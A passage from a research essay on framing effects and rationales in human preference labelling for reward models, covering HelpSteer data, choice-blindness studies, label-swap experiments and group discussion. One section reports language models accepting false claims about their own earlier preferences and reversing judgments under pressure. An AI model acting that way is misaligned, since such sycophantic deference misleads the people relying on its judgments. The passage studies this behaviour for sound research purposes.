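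Annotators could face the same situation when they rank several responses at once. Suppose responses A and B are hard to compare, and C is a copy of B with an added factual error. An annotator can easily defend choosing B by pointing out that it is C without the error, but that isn't a reason to think B is better than A. Annotators whose reasons go to a reviewer resemble the students who expected to face their class, as do annotators who discuss their choices in a group. Simonson expected the effect to weaken when people know what their evaluators prefer, so detailed guidelines might reduce it. But the annotators would then be choosing what the reviewer wants, which is acceptable if their job is to extend the designers' judgment but not if it is to report their own preferences.

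Thinking can also strengthen framing effects. *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007) links larger framing effects to effortful, constructive thinking, in which people have to fill gaps in an ambiguous problem. When contextual cues made such thinking less necessary, effort no longer enlarged the effect. LeBoeuf and Shafir describe a similar pattern in research on persuasion. Messages that stressed losses were more effective than those that stressed gains at persuading people to check for signs of disease, but only among people who enjoy thinking.

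Asking for reasons could make choices worse even if it shrank the frame gap. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a 1991 paper by Wilson and Schooler, which found that people who analysed their reasons could make worse decisions by experts' standards. One possible cause is that people give more weight to whatever is easy to defend. Simonson cites Slovic's similar concern that people may reject the better option because they rely on features they can easily justify and neglect others that matter. An annotator can point to a factual error more easily than to a slightly cold tone. If the tone matters more to the user, requiring a reason for every label could lead annotators to favour the worse response under every wording, and a test of the frame gap would not reveal this.

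### Which arguments come to mind first

Query theory explains how people can think carefully and still follow the frame. It holds that people evaluate options by searching their memory for arguments in favour of one option, then for arguments in favour of the other. The first search interferes with the second, so people find more arguments for the option they consider first and are more likely to choose it. A frame influences the choice by changing which option they consider first. In the disease problem, describing the certain programme as "200 people will be saved" makes it attractive, so people start with arguments for it. Describing it as "400 people will die" makes it unattractive, so they start with arguments for the risky programme.

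*Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments* (Wall, Crookes and colleagues, 2020) tested this account on a version of the disease problem with 720 expected deaths. In the first study, 170 online workers typed their thoughts one at a time, chose a programme, and then marked which option each thought supported. The certain programme received 71% of the choices when the problem described lives saved and 55% when it described lives lost.

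To measure order, Wall and colleagues ranked each person's relevant thoughts from first to last and calculated

D = 2 × (R(risky) − R(certain)) / n

where R is the median rank of the thoughts that support an option and n is the total number of such thoughts. Suppose someone lists two thoughts for the certain programme and then two for the risky one. The median ranks are 1.5 and 3.5, so D = 2 × 2 / 4 = 1, the highest possible value. The reverse order gives −1. The average was 0.40 under the "saved" wording and 0.14 under the "die" wording, a difference just short of significance. The number of thoughts differed more clearly. People listed 1.18 more thoughts for the certain programme than for the risky one under the first wording, but only 0.41 more under the second.

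A measure that combined the order and number of people's arguments predicted their choices and statistically accounted for most of the framing effect. The same result would also occur if people formed a preference at once and then listed arguments to support it. *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?* applies the same theory to another kind of frame, the label on a carbon emissions fee, which the researchers called either a "tax" or an "offset". Wall and colleagues report that the label changed the pattern of arguments among Republicans but not among Democrats.

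### Asking for reasons on both sides

Wall and colleagues tested whether the order of arguments affects choices by controlling that order. In their second study, 534 people had to list arguments for both programmes, and a random half started with the certain one. Some people therefore followed the order that the frame encourages, which is the certain programme first when the problem describes lives saved and the risky one first when it describes lives lost. The others followed the reverse order. The wording changed the log-odds of choosing the certain programme by 1.76 in the encouraged order and by only 0.70 in the reverse order, though the smaller effect was still significant. A fourth study, with 576 people and a more vivid story about children with Ebola, gave nearly the same figures, 1.65 and 0.61.

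So the order of arguments does affect the choice, and people who argue against the frame first are less influenced by it. But it matters how a company would use this finding. Converting the results of the second study back into percentages gives roughly these shares for the certain programme:

| Arguments listed first | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the certain programme | 77% | 49% | 28 points |
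| For the risky programme | 66% | 36% | 30 points |

The reduction appears only when people who read "saved" start with the risky programme and people who read "die" start with the certain one. The gap is then 17 points (66% against 49%). With the opposite pairing it is 41 points. If everyone uses the same order, the gap is just under 30 points whichever order they use, and changing the order moves the result by about 12 points. A form that always asks for the merits of response A first could therefore favour A. The result would then depend on the layout of the form as well as the wording of the question.

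Assigning the order at random would prevent a consistent advantage for A, but the average gap would still be just under 30 points. To get the smaller gap, a company has to know which response the wording favours and ask for arguments for the other one first. This is easy when the wording is "saved" or "die". For a question such as "Which response is more helpful?", the favoured response may differ from pair to pair, so the company would have to measure the framing effect before trying to remove it.

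A prompt that asks for both sides but lets people choose the order may do even less, because the frame can then determine which side they start with. In the first study by Wall and colleagues, where people listed their thoughts freely, the wording changed the log-odds by 0.69, almost exactly the same as in the reversed order of the second study. With the vivid story, the change was 1.25 under free listing, about twice that under the reversed order. These comparisons are between separate samples and give conflicting results on whether a reversed order is any better than free listing. Everyone in the four studies also listed arguments of some kind before choosing, so the experiments cannot show whether listing arguments reduces the framing effect compared with choosing without listing any.

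## What do written rationales add to preference data for language models?

The experiments on students and online workers give little reason to expect that a comment box will make annotators less sensitive to framing. But a written rationale might be useful in other ways. Writing it could change the annotator's judgment, reading it could help a reviewer decide whether to trust the label, and engineers could train a model on the text as well as the choice. A rationale that is useful for one of these purposes may be much less useful for the others.

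### How annotators justify their preferences in HelpSteer

Two public datasets from Nvidia contain justifications written by human annotators. For the earlier one, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated two responses separately on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, indicated how much better it was, and justified the preference in a free-text box. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted to discourage them from avoiding a choice. The guidelines contained little about how to write a justification but a lot about what should decide the preference. Following the user's instructions mattered most, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

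The final set contains 24,698 justifications, which average four sentences. Nearly all (98%) mention both responses. Most open with a statement that one response is better, and 47% of these statements contain the word "because". The other opening statements give a preference without a reason, although later sentences may supply one.

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify a subset of the justifications by topic. It labeled 78% as discussing helpfulness and 61% as discussing correctness, but only 6% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. Annotators may also have learned from the guidelines which reasons to write down.

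Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whatever they read last. Their written justifications are unlikely to show which explanation is right, because people seldom know that position influenced them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

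Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected the later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has preferences on about 40,000 pairs of responses from more than 6,400 annotators. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Each annotator wrote 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness of each response, without mentioning the other response, and then 10 to 50 words to justify the preference. The guidelines list this writing after the rating and ranking, so annotators who followed that order chose before they wrote anything. They could use a search engine, but not a language model.

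Both teams asked three to five people about each pair, kept the three most similar answers, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. In the earlier dataset, this raised a standard measure of agreement (1 is perfect) from 0.49 to 0.84. Dropping pairs whose average was close to a tie raised it further, to 0.88. Much of the high agreement in the published data therefore comes from filtering, and it is not evidence that writing justifications made annotators more reliable.

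### Do rationales change what annotators prefer?

Neither dataset can show whether writing a justification reduces the frame gap, because every annotator had to write one and the researchers did not vary the wording of the question.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested more directly how people respond to machine-written rationales. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests of common sense, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and had the language model GPT-4o argue for and against the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. The ratings without any argument come from an earlier study.

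| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

People rated the same answer 0.6 to 1.1 points higher after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it. But even an argument in favour lowered the ratings of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious fact is "plausible", readers infer that it is only plausible.

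When participants saw both arguments, they rated the correct and wrong answers closer together than they had originally. The difference fell from 1.77 points to 0.97 on Social IQA and from 1.94 to 1.46 on CommonsenseQA. The participants judged everyday facts one answer at a time, so the effect on annotators who compare AI responses could be larger or smaller. But if it is similar, showing annotators a machine-written critique of one response would add a new framing effect, and showing critiques of both may make a clear difference in quality look smaller than it is. This is a good reason for a rule like HelpSteer3's ban on language models.

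### Can a reviewer learn from a rationale whether a label is right?

Wrong labels can go unnoticed for a long time. Wu cites UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of GPT-4 ratings that had a scoring bug. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. A rationale that does not fit the recorded choice might reveal such an error sooner, if people describe the choice they actually made.

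Wu ran a choice-blindness experiment on preference labeling. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for online studies, and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset by Anthropic. After each choice, participants saw one response alone on the next page, under a heading that said they had selected it. On half of the trials, Wu also asked them to justify the choice. On four trials per person, he secretly showed the response they had rejected.

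Of the 200 swaps, 182 (91%) went undetected, meaning that the participant did not write that this was the wrong response. The justifications varied more than this figure suggests:

- In 18, participants objected to the swap.
- In 69, they did not object but described features of the response they had originally chosen.
- In 42, they described features of the response they had rejected. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet.
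- The remaining 71 were too vague to match with either response, such as "Good response. I like it".

Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) clearly defended the rejected response and so would have supported the wrong response. A reviewer who compared each justification with the text on the page could in principle have found evidence of the swap in 87 cases, but would have learned nothing in the other 71. The length of a justification would not have helped, because justifications for undetected swaps were as long as genuine ones.

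The 91% is the share of swaps that drew no objection, not an estimate of how many preference labels are wrong. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses, and the participants' original clicks recorded what they had chosen. Wu did not vary the wording of the question, so his experiment does not measure a frame gap. He also concedes that professional platforms often keep both responses on the screen, which would make a swap easier to notice. Some participants probably noticed a swap but said nothing, since nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. All 18 objections came from 11 people, so the true rate is less certain than it would be with 200 independent trials.

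Wu recommends asking annotators to state their criteria before they choose, but his experiment doesn't test this because participants wrote their justifications after choosing. His results do suggest a risk in asking afterwards. He cites experiments in which people who had unknowingly accepted a swapped face went on to prefer it in later choices. An annotator who defends a mistaken click may likewise repeat the mistake.

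Some language models are more likely to reject a false claim about which response they preferred if they have written down their reasons. Wu had 15 models from 2024 and 2025 judge pairs of responses, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. With their reasons still in the conversation, nine models almost never accepted this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the models had given only a bare choice, four accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. But when told to reconsider because the other response was much better, the models changed their minds at a median rate of 91%, even with their reasons still in the conversation.

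### What reading behaviour reveals

Reviewers can also look at how annotators read, which doesn't depend on what annotators say about themselves. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts and their paired responses, also from HH-RLHF, so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Each pair went to three of the 300 annotators.

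Annotators re-read some of the text in 54% of trials, most often in the response they chose. They also skipped more of the rejected response than of the chosen one, especially toward the end. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read a section than those who disagreed, but they had read no more of the text. Those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

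de Langis and colleagues also asked annotators for the reason behind each choice. The link between these reasons and agreement fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). This was a weak test of rationales, because annotators only picked from five options, one of which was "More Helpful", when the question had been which response was more helpful.

The differences in reading behaviour are small, and they do not show that re-reading causes agreement. Annotators who agree may also have been influenced by the same framing. Reading traces may be more useful for checking a particular rationale. If an annotator criticises the conclusion of a response but never uncovered the last paragraph, the reviewer has good reason to doubt the label.

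### How much damage do wrong labels do?

The value of catching wrong labels depends on how much they harm the reward model. To measure this, Wu trained reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in a random share of them. He used two base models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). His main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which a reward model scores the preferred response above the other one in new pairs. The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were swapped with DeBERTa as the base model, and when 32.6% were swapped with Gemma.

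Accuracy fell much less. DeBERTa's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. To see why, suppose a share p of the original labels favours response A, and someone swaps a random share s of them. The share that favours A is then

p′ = ½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½)

If A's share is 75%, swapping 10% of the labels reduces it to 70% and reduces A's Bradley-Terry lead from 1.10 to 0.85. Swapping 30% reduces them to 60% and 0.41. A stays ahead as long as fewer than 50% of the labels are swapped, and accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. In practice, accuracy still falls a little because a model trained on limited data gets some close pairs wrong.

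Accuracy can stay stable even when many predictions change. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, but almost as many of these changes were improvements as mistakes. The drop of 4.5 points is roughly a quarter of the model's advantage over chance, which was only about 17 points even with the original labels.

The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the clear pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed it. With the close pairs swapped, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random (44%).

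Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns most from close pairs. This partly follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. A correctly labelled pair changes the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(d), where d is the lead the model already gives to the preferred response. This factor is 0.5 for a tie but only 0.05 for a lead of three points, so a model that has learned the clear pairs has little more to learn from them. But swapping the label on a pair with a three-point lead raises the factor to 0.95 and changes the scores in the wrong direction, so the formula alone does not explain why swapping clear pairs did so little harm.

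Wu suspects that people are also most likely to accept a swap on close pairs, which would be worrying. His evidence comes from the language models, which accepted false claims more often when their preference was "weak". But he counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label in the dataset, and a model can disagree with people while being quite sure of its choice.

Wrong labels also affect which responses a model gives. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and scored that response with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with a reward model trained on half-swapped labels was no better than selecting at random. But that model's own scores for the selected responses kept rising as the number of responses to choose from increased, so an engineer who watched only those scores would have thought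 the process was working.

Random swaps are a lenient test for framing because they only pull the scores toward a tie. A frame pushes labels toward one response and can reverse the ranking, as the "discard" question did in the example of 100 annotators.

### Training a model on the reasons

A rationale could also teach a model why one response is better, which the model has to infer when it sees only a label. Wang and colleagues tested this with the HelpSteer2 data by training Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a justification and then name the better response. They also trained the same model to do this without the justification, and compared the two versions on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs for testing reward models.

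| Training | Overall | Hard chat comparisons | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Full justifications | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Choice only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry reward model | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

Justifications helped slightly on hard chat comparisons, which most resemble the training data, but made the model much worse at mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model learns why a response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating human explanations. They warn that larger datasets or more structured justifications could give a different result. They also chose which version of each model to report by its RewardBench score, so a difference of one or two points may not mean much.

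Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer3 data to train models to critique a response before scoring it. The best of these scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a harder test, compared with 82.4% for the best Bradley-Terry model, but it needed more than 100 times as much computation per judgment. The gain is not good evidence for collecting reasons from annotators, because the models wrote the critiques themselves and the two kinds of model started from different language models.

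None of these tests varied the wording of the annotators' question. In the earlier example, annotators asked which response to keep would probably write about B's strength, and those asked which to discard would write about its flaw. A model trained on these rationales could learn that B has both, which it could not learn from the labels alone. But it would still learn to prefer B from the "keep" data and A from the "discard" data. To get a single preference, engineers would have to decide how much the strength and the flaw should count, and that decision would then be subject to the framing effect.

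## Does discussion among annotators reduce framing effects?

In the running example, annotators who answer the "keep" question look for B's strength, and those who answer the "discard" question look for its flaw. If the two groups talked before choosing, each could point out what the other had overlooked, and the wording might matter less. But an annotation platform normally shows everyone the same question, so five people who all looked for strengths will mostly tell each other about strengths and may end up more convinced than before.

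Psychological research gives some support to this worry. *From individual preference construction to group decisions* (Milch, Weber and colleagues, 2009) cites studies in which groups moved toward or away from risk depending on how many arguments each side had and how persuasive they were. It also cites experiments in which group members often failed to mention facts that only they knew. So even when one annotator has noticed the flaw, the others may never hear about it.

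### Majorities can enlarge a frame gap without persuading anyone

Suppose annotators work in groups of three, and each group simply adopts the answer that most of its members gave in private. Under the "keep" question each member chooses B with probability p = 0.65, so the chance that B wins the group is

3p² − 2p³ = 3(0.65)² − 2(0.65)³ ≈ 0.72

The same calculation for other kinds of groups gives these figures:

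| Questions the three members answered | Groups that choose B |
|---|---|
| All "keep" | 72% |
| Two "keep", one "discard" | 63% |
| One "keep", two "discard" | 52% |
| All "discard" | 43% |

When all members of a group share a frame, the gap grows from 20 points to 29, even without discussion. In groups of five it would be 36 points. A majority vote exaggerates any lean the members already have, including one caused by the wording.

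In mixed groups, the gap between the two possible majorities is only 10 points. Sorting annotators by the question they personally answered gives an even smaller gap. With equal numbers of both kinds of mixed group, 59% of the "keep" members and 56% of the "discard" members end up with B, a gap of 3 points. If every group had two members from each side, this gap would be zero, because both sides would always leave with the same answer. A researcher who compared only "keep" and "discard" members would conclude that the framing effect had disappeared, even though the result still depended on which question most of the group had answered.

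### Experiments on groups

People in real groups also persuade each other. Yaniv (2011), in *Group diversity and decision quality*, gave people one of two descriptions of a choice between a risky and a risk-free option, asked which they preferred, and then had them consider the same or a related problem in a group. Groups whose members had all seen the same description took more extreme positions than the individuals had, which amplified the framing effect. In groups whose members had seen different descriptions, preferences converged and the effect fell to zero. Some of that fall may be the kind of arithmetic just described, since members who settle on a common answer can no longer differ by frame. The way the researcher sorts people doesn't explain the amplification in same-frame groups, though majority voting alone could produce it.

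Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, compared four situations. Some people read one description of a problem and answered alone, and others also read the opposing description. The rest discussed the problem, either with people who had read the same description or with people who had read the other one. Reading the opposing description and talking with people who had read it each limited the framing effect, and often removed it.

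The success of counter-arguments suggests that mixed discussion may help because annotators see the other description, not because they talk to each other. A company could therefore show annotators both descriptions before they choose and avoid the cost of organising groups. It would have to decide who writes the counter-argument, and would risk the side effect that Palta and colleagues found with machine-written arguments, where reading both sides made correct and wrong answers look more alike.

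Milch and colleagues describe two experiments with conflicting results on how discussion changes framing effects when everyone in a group shares a frame. In 1986, Neale and colleagues had people answer alone and then in a group with the same wording, and found a smaller framing effect in the groups. In 1993, Paese and colleagues gave some groups the wording their members had seen alone and others the opposite wording. On a version of the disease problem, the framing effect was larger in groups that kept the same wording, at least when the wording described gains, and smaller in groups that switched.

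Milch and colleagues suspected that forming an opinion before a group discussion matters, because someone who has already chosen may want to defend the choice. They recruited 34 groups of three people who already knew each other from student clubs or work. The task was a variant of the disease problem, in which a virus threatened 600 students and the programmes either protected or failed to protect them. In about half the groups, members chose alone before discussing the same wording together. The other groups first saw the problem together. All groups had to agree on one answer.

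| Who decided | Risky programme, gain wording | Risky programme, loss wording | Frame gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 individuals, before discussion | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 18 groups of those same people | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 16 groups new to the problem | 60% | 83% | 23 points |

Discussion did not change the percentages among people who had already decided. Milch and colleagues describe the framing effect as medium-sized for individuals (a correlation of 0.40) and small for groups (0.27), but the percentages in the table imply only about 0.32 for individuals. Their direct tests found no significant difference between individuals and groups, but had little chance of detecting one. Across all 34 groups, the framing gap was 26 points with a margin of error of about 30, so discussion could have eliminated the framing effect or greatly increased it.

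Group discussion changed the reasons people wrote down more than it changed their choices. Individuals mentioned helping or saving people about twice as often under the gain wording as under the loss wording (1.13 times on average, against 0.57). In groups, this difference largely disappeared (0.78 against 0.63). But groups still mentioned illness or death far more under the loss wording (0.56 times, against 0.11). Milch and colleagues had expected someone in each group to notice that protecting 200 of 600 people means leaving 400 unprotected, and the others to accept the point at once. If that happened, it did not reliably change the decision.

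In Milch and colleagues' second task, groups chose between prize money now and a larger sum in three months. The "delay" wording started from $65 today and offered more for waiting. The other wording started from $75 in three months and offered less for taking it early. The study measured patience with a discount factor, where 1 means a group doesn't mind waiting at all. Earlier studies had found people less patient under the "delay" wording, and individuals in this study leaned the same way (0.54 against 0.64), though not significantly. Groups new to the problem did the opposite, with 0.94 under the "delay" wording and 0.57 under the other. They also talked for 7 minutes on average under the "delay" wording, while other groups took between 2.6 and 3.5.

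Discussion appears to have produced this framing effect, since individuals did not show it. A company that tested only whether discussion removes existing gaps would miss this effect. But the result comes from only 15 groups, and Milch and colleagues concede that the two versions are not exactly equivalent, though nearly so, and that these groups may simply have been more patient.

In *Web-conferencing as a viable method for group decision research*, Handgraaf, Milch and colleagues (2012) later added 33 groups to the virus problem sample, for a total of 67. The new groups met by conference call. They report the expected framing effects, with no difference between online and face-to-face groups. Deciding alone beforehand had no effect on the groups' decisions. Again, everyone in a group had seen the same wording.

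The experiments give no good reason to expect that discussion will reduce framing effects among annotators who all saw the same framing. The case for groups whose members saw different framings is better, but it depends on annotators hearing the framing they didn't see.

### What studies of annotation measured

Researchers who have crowd workers discuss their labels usually want to know whether discussion makes the labels more accurate or brings the workers into agreement. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, a task with official rules and therefore correct answers.

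The workers first labeled ten texts alone. The software then put them into groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They exchanged reasons in a text chat under invented names, over two rounds. Each then gave a final label, which could be "irresolvable", and nobody saw the others' final labels until all had answered.

On the factual task, workers were more accurate after discussing their labels. Two smaller comparison groups did not improve, one of 26 workers who saw how the others had voted but could not talk to them, and one of 24 who simply reconsidered their labels. So the gain seems to have come from the exchange of reasons. The measured gain may be somewhat too large, because Schaekermann and colleagues left out labels that workers had changed to "irresolvable", and those were probably among the hardest.

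The researchers also report that discussion discouraged groupthink, the tendency to go along with the majority. When a group was split two to one, it settled on the majority's answer about half the time. The other half includes groups that stayed divided as well as those in which the minority won, so the finding does not mean that both sides were equally persuasive. The payment scheme also rewarded unanimity. The researchers offered workers an extra 50 cents for each case in which everyone in the group gave the correct answer, but because few cases had a known correct answer, they paid it to every group that agreed on one of the two labels.

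Disagreements were harder to resolve when the workers attributed them to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Knowing these reasons could help a company that collects preferences. For example, if two annotators discover that they read "helpful" differently, the company can clarify the question.

Groups were more likely to agree when one member wrote much more than the others. On the factual task, these groups were also more likely to be right, perhaps because the talkative member had a good argument. This pattern is a concern for questions of taste, which have no correct answer to show whether the group had good reason to side with that member.

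Neither Schaekermann and colleagues nor *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) varied the wording of the question, so neither study can show whether discussion reduced framing effects. In the 2025 study, annotators labeled sentences about autism. Working alone, half of them called some sentences ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) but not anti-autistic. As a group, they called those same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. They also felt less confident labeling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and chose "unrelated" instead. Discussion reduced a finer set of categories to two, which may look like progress if one measures only agreement.

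Neither study concerned AI responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did, but its annotators worked alone. When they judged 75 pairs of responses again in a second session, they preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% for pairs in which they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% for pairs in which they had called one "slightly better". A before-and-after study of discussion has to allow for this, because about a third of the answers might have changed without any discussion.

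### The statistical cost

Labels that people give after talking to each other contain less information than the same number of independent labels. Suppose n people discuss in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two members of the same group. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent labels that would estimate an average equally well, is

n(effective) = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

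Each label now shares part of its random error with m − 1 others, so the errors cancel less. With 100 people in groups of five and ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 and the effective sample is about 33. If every group reaches a consensus, ρ is 1 and the effective sample is 20, one per group. For this reason, Handgraaf and colleagues treat the group as the unit of analysis. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) makes the related point that the "wisdom of crowds" relies on people having independent access to some true information.

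A company that ignores the correlation will trust its data too much. It would expect an average of 100 labels to be off by about 5 points, when the typical error is nearly 9. The experiment described earlier, with 750 people in each of four conditions, would also need more people. Each of the two conditions with discussion would need about 2,250 people to provide as much information as 750 working alone.

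Mixed groups partly avoid this problem. If each group includes people who answered each question, any influence shared by the whole group cancels out when researchers compare its members, so correlation within the group makes the comparison more precise. But as the majority example showed, consensus can shrink the difference between those members to almost nothing. To find out whether a group's answer depends on which question the majority answered, researchers have to compare whole groups, and then the formula applies in full.

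### Where the effect can move

Group composition is the most obvious new source of framing effects. A company that recruits more people through one version of its interface could change which question the majority in most groups had answered, and so change the result without noticing.

The first speaker may matter too. Wall and colleagues found that individuals were influenced by whichever arguments they listed first. A group that starts with one member's case for B could be influenced in the same way, although the experiments did not involve groups. Collecting private labels before the discussion at least records what the other members thought before they heard that speaker.

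A facilitator also has some control over which arguments people hear. In the Delphi method, experts revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds, and between rounds a facilitator summarises their answers and filters out irrelevant reasons. Filtering can keep the discussion on topic, but if the facilitator considers B's flaw minor and leaves it out of the summary, the group loses the description that was supposed to counter the frame. Schaekermann and colleagues passed on the reasons unfiltered.

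Briefing material raises a similar difficulty because someone must choose and order the examples. Discussion can also create new briefing material. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), group members first judge an item independently, then compare their judgments and together propose a guideline for similar cases. If a group whose members had all seen the same framing wrote such a guideline for preference labels, that framing could influence annotators who had never seen the original question.

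### A design that could tell

To test discussion properly, researchers would randomly assign each annotator to one of the two wordings and collect a private label before anyone talks. They would then randomly assign annotators to reconsider alone after the same delay, discuss with people who saw the same wording, or join a mixed group. Half the mixed groups would have a "keep" majority and half a "discard" majority. Another set of annotators could read the other wording without discussion, which would show whether discussion adds anything beyond seeing both wordings.

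Afterwards, each annotator would give a second private label before seeing the others' final answers, and could leave the case unresolved. Private labels avoid forcing a consensus and preserve disagreement that a group verdict would hide. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) similarly recommends keeping each annotator's label in preference data so that reward models can represent differences between people.

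For same-frame groups, the researchers would compare the frame gap in the second labels with the gap among people who reconsidered alone. They would compare mixed groups that have a "keep" majority with those that have a "discard" majority. They should also rotate the first speaker, use more than one facilitator and briefing, and record each of these to check whether the outcome varies with them. A few groups should skip the first private label, because in Milch and colleagues' prize-money task, people who had decided beforehand responded differently from people who had not.

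Dropouts can also bias the results. Schaekermann and colleagues had to exclude 110 of their 418 groups because too many members, or the only dissenter, had left. If the people who leave are those who expect to be outvoted, the remaining groups will agree more easily than the original groups would have. Researchers should therefore report the private first labels of everyone who left.

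## How often do different question formats give different preferences?

A company can ask annotators for the same preference in two formats, such as rating each response and then choosing between them, and look for contradictions. The contradictions are informative only if they are caused by the formats rather than by ordinary inconsistency, and most studies have trouble telling these two causes apart.

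### A reversal with numbers

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets to make choices and prices conflict. Their earlier work suggested that people who choose between bets look mainly at the probabilities, while people who set prices look mainly at the amounts of money. One pair was:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 on average
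- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 on average

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between such bets and, about an hour later, named the lowest price they would accept to sell each one. On average they priced the safe bets 7 cents below their expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it. Someone who made these average errors would ask $3.88 for the safe bet and $7.50 for the long shot, even after choosing to play the safe bet.

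Across six pairs of bets, students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of answers. They did the reverse in only 3.1%. Random mistakes don't explain this imbalance well. The students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. If they had one preference and just made mistakes, about half of their choices would have to be mistakes, which amounts to choosing at random. Yet 65% of the students never called a preference "slight", and they felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

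The contradictions were less common when people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept (27.1% in the expected direction and 12.7% in the other). They persisted when 14 students played for real money after long instructions and repeated practice (32.1% in the expected direction and 4.8% in the other).

Lichtenstein and Slovic also published an interview with a student who had chosen a safe bet three times but always put a higher price on the long shot, most recently 550 points versus 400 for the safe bet. Lichtenstein showed him that she could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 401, leaving him with no bet and 149 fewer points. He agreed that he might have to change something. But he still preferred to play the safe bet and thought that a price of 399 for the long shot would not be right for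 him, so pointing out the contradiction did not reveal which answer was his real preference.

### Weight and comparison

Two other accounts explain why formats can disagree even when no money is involved. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in 1988 that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose between two options than when they fill in a number to make the options equal. This would explain the conflicting answers to the highway problem described earlier, if people consider lives more important than cost.

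Hsee's 1996 explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. He asked people what they would pay for two music dictionaries, one in perfect condition with 10,000 entries and the other with a torn cover and 20,000 entries. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. People who saw only one offered more if it was the smaller one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

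Similarly, an annotator who rates one response at a time can easily spot a broken formatting rule but has more trouble judging whether an explanation is thorough without a more thorough one to compare it with.

### Ratings and rankings of AI responses

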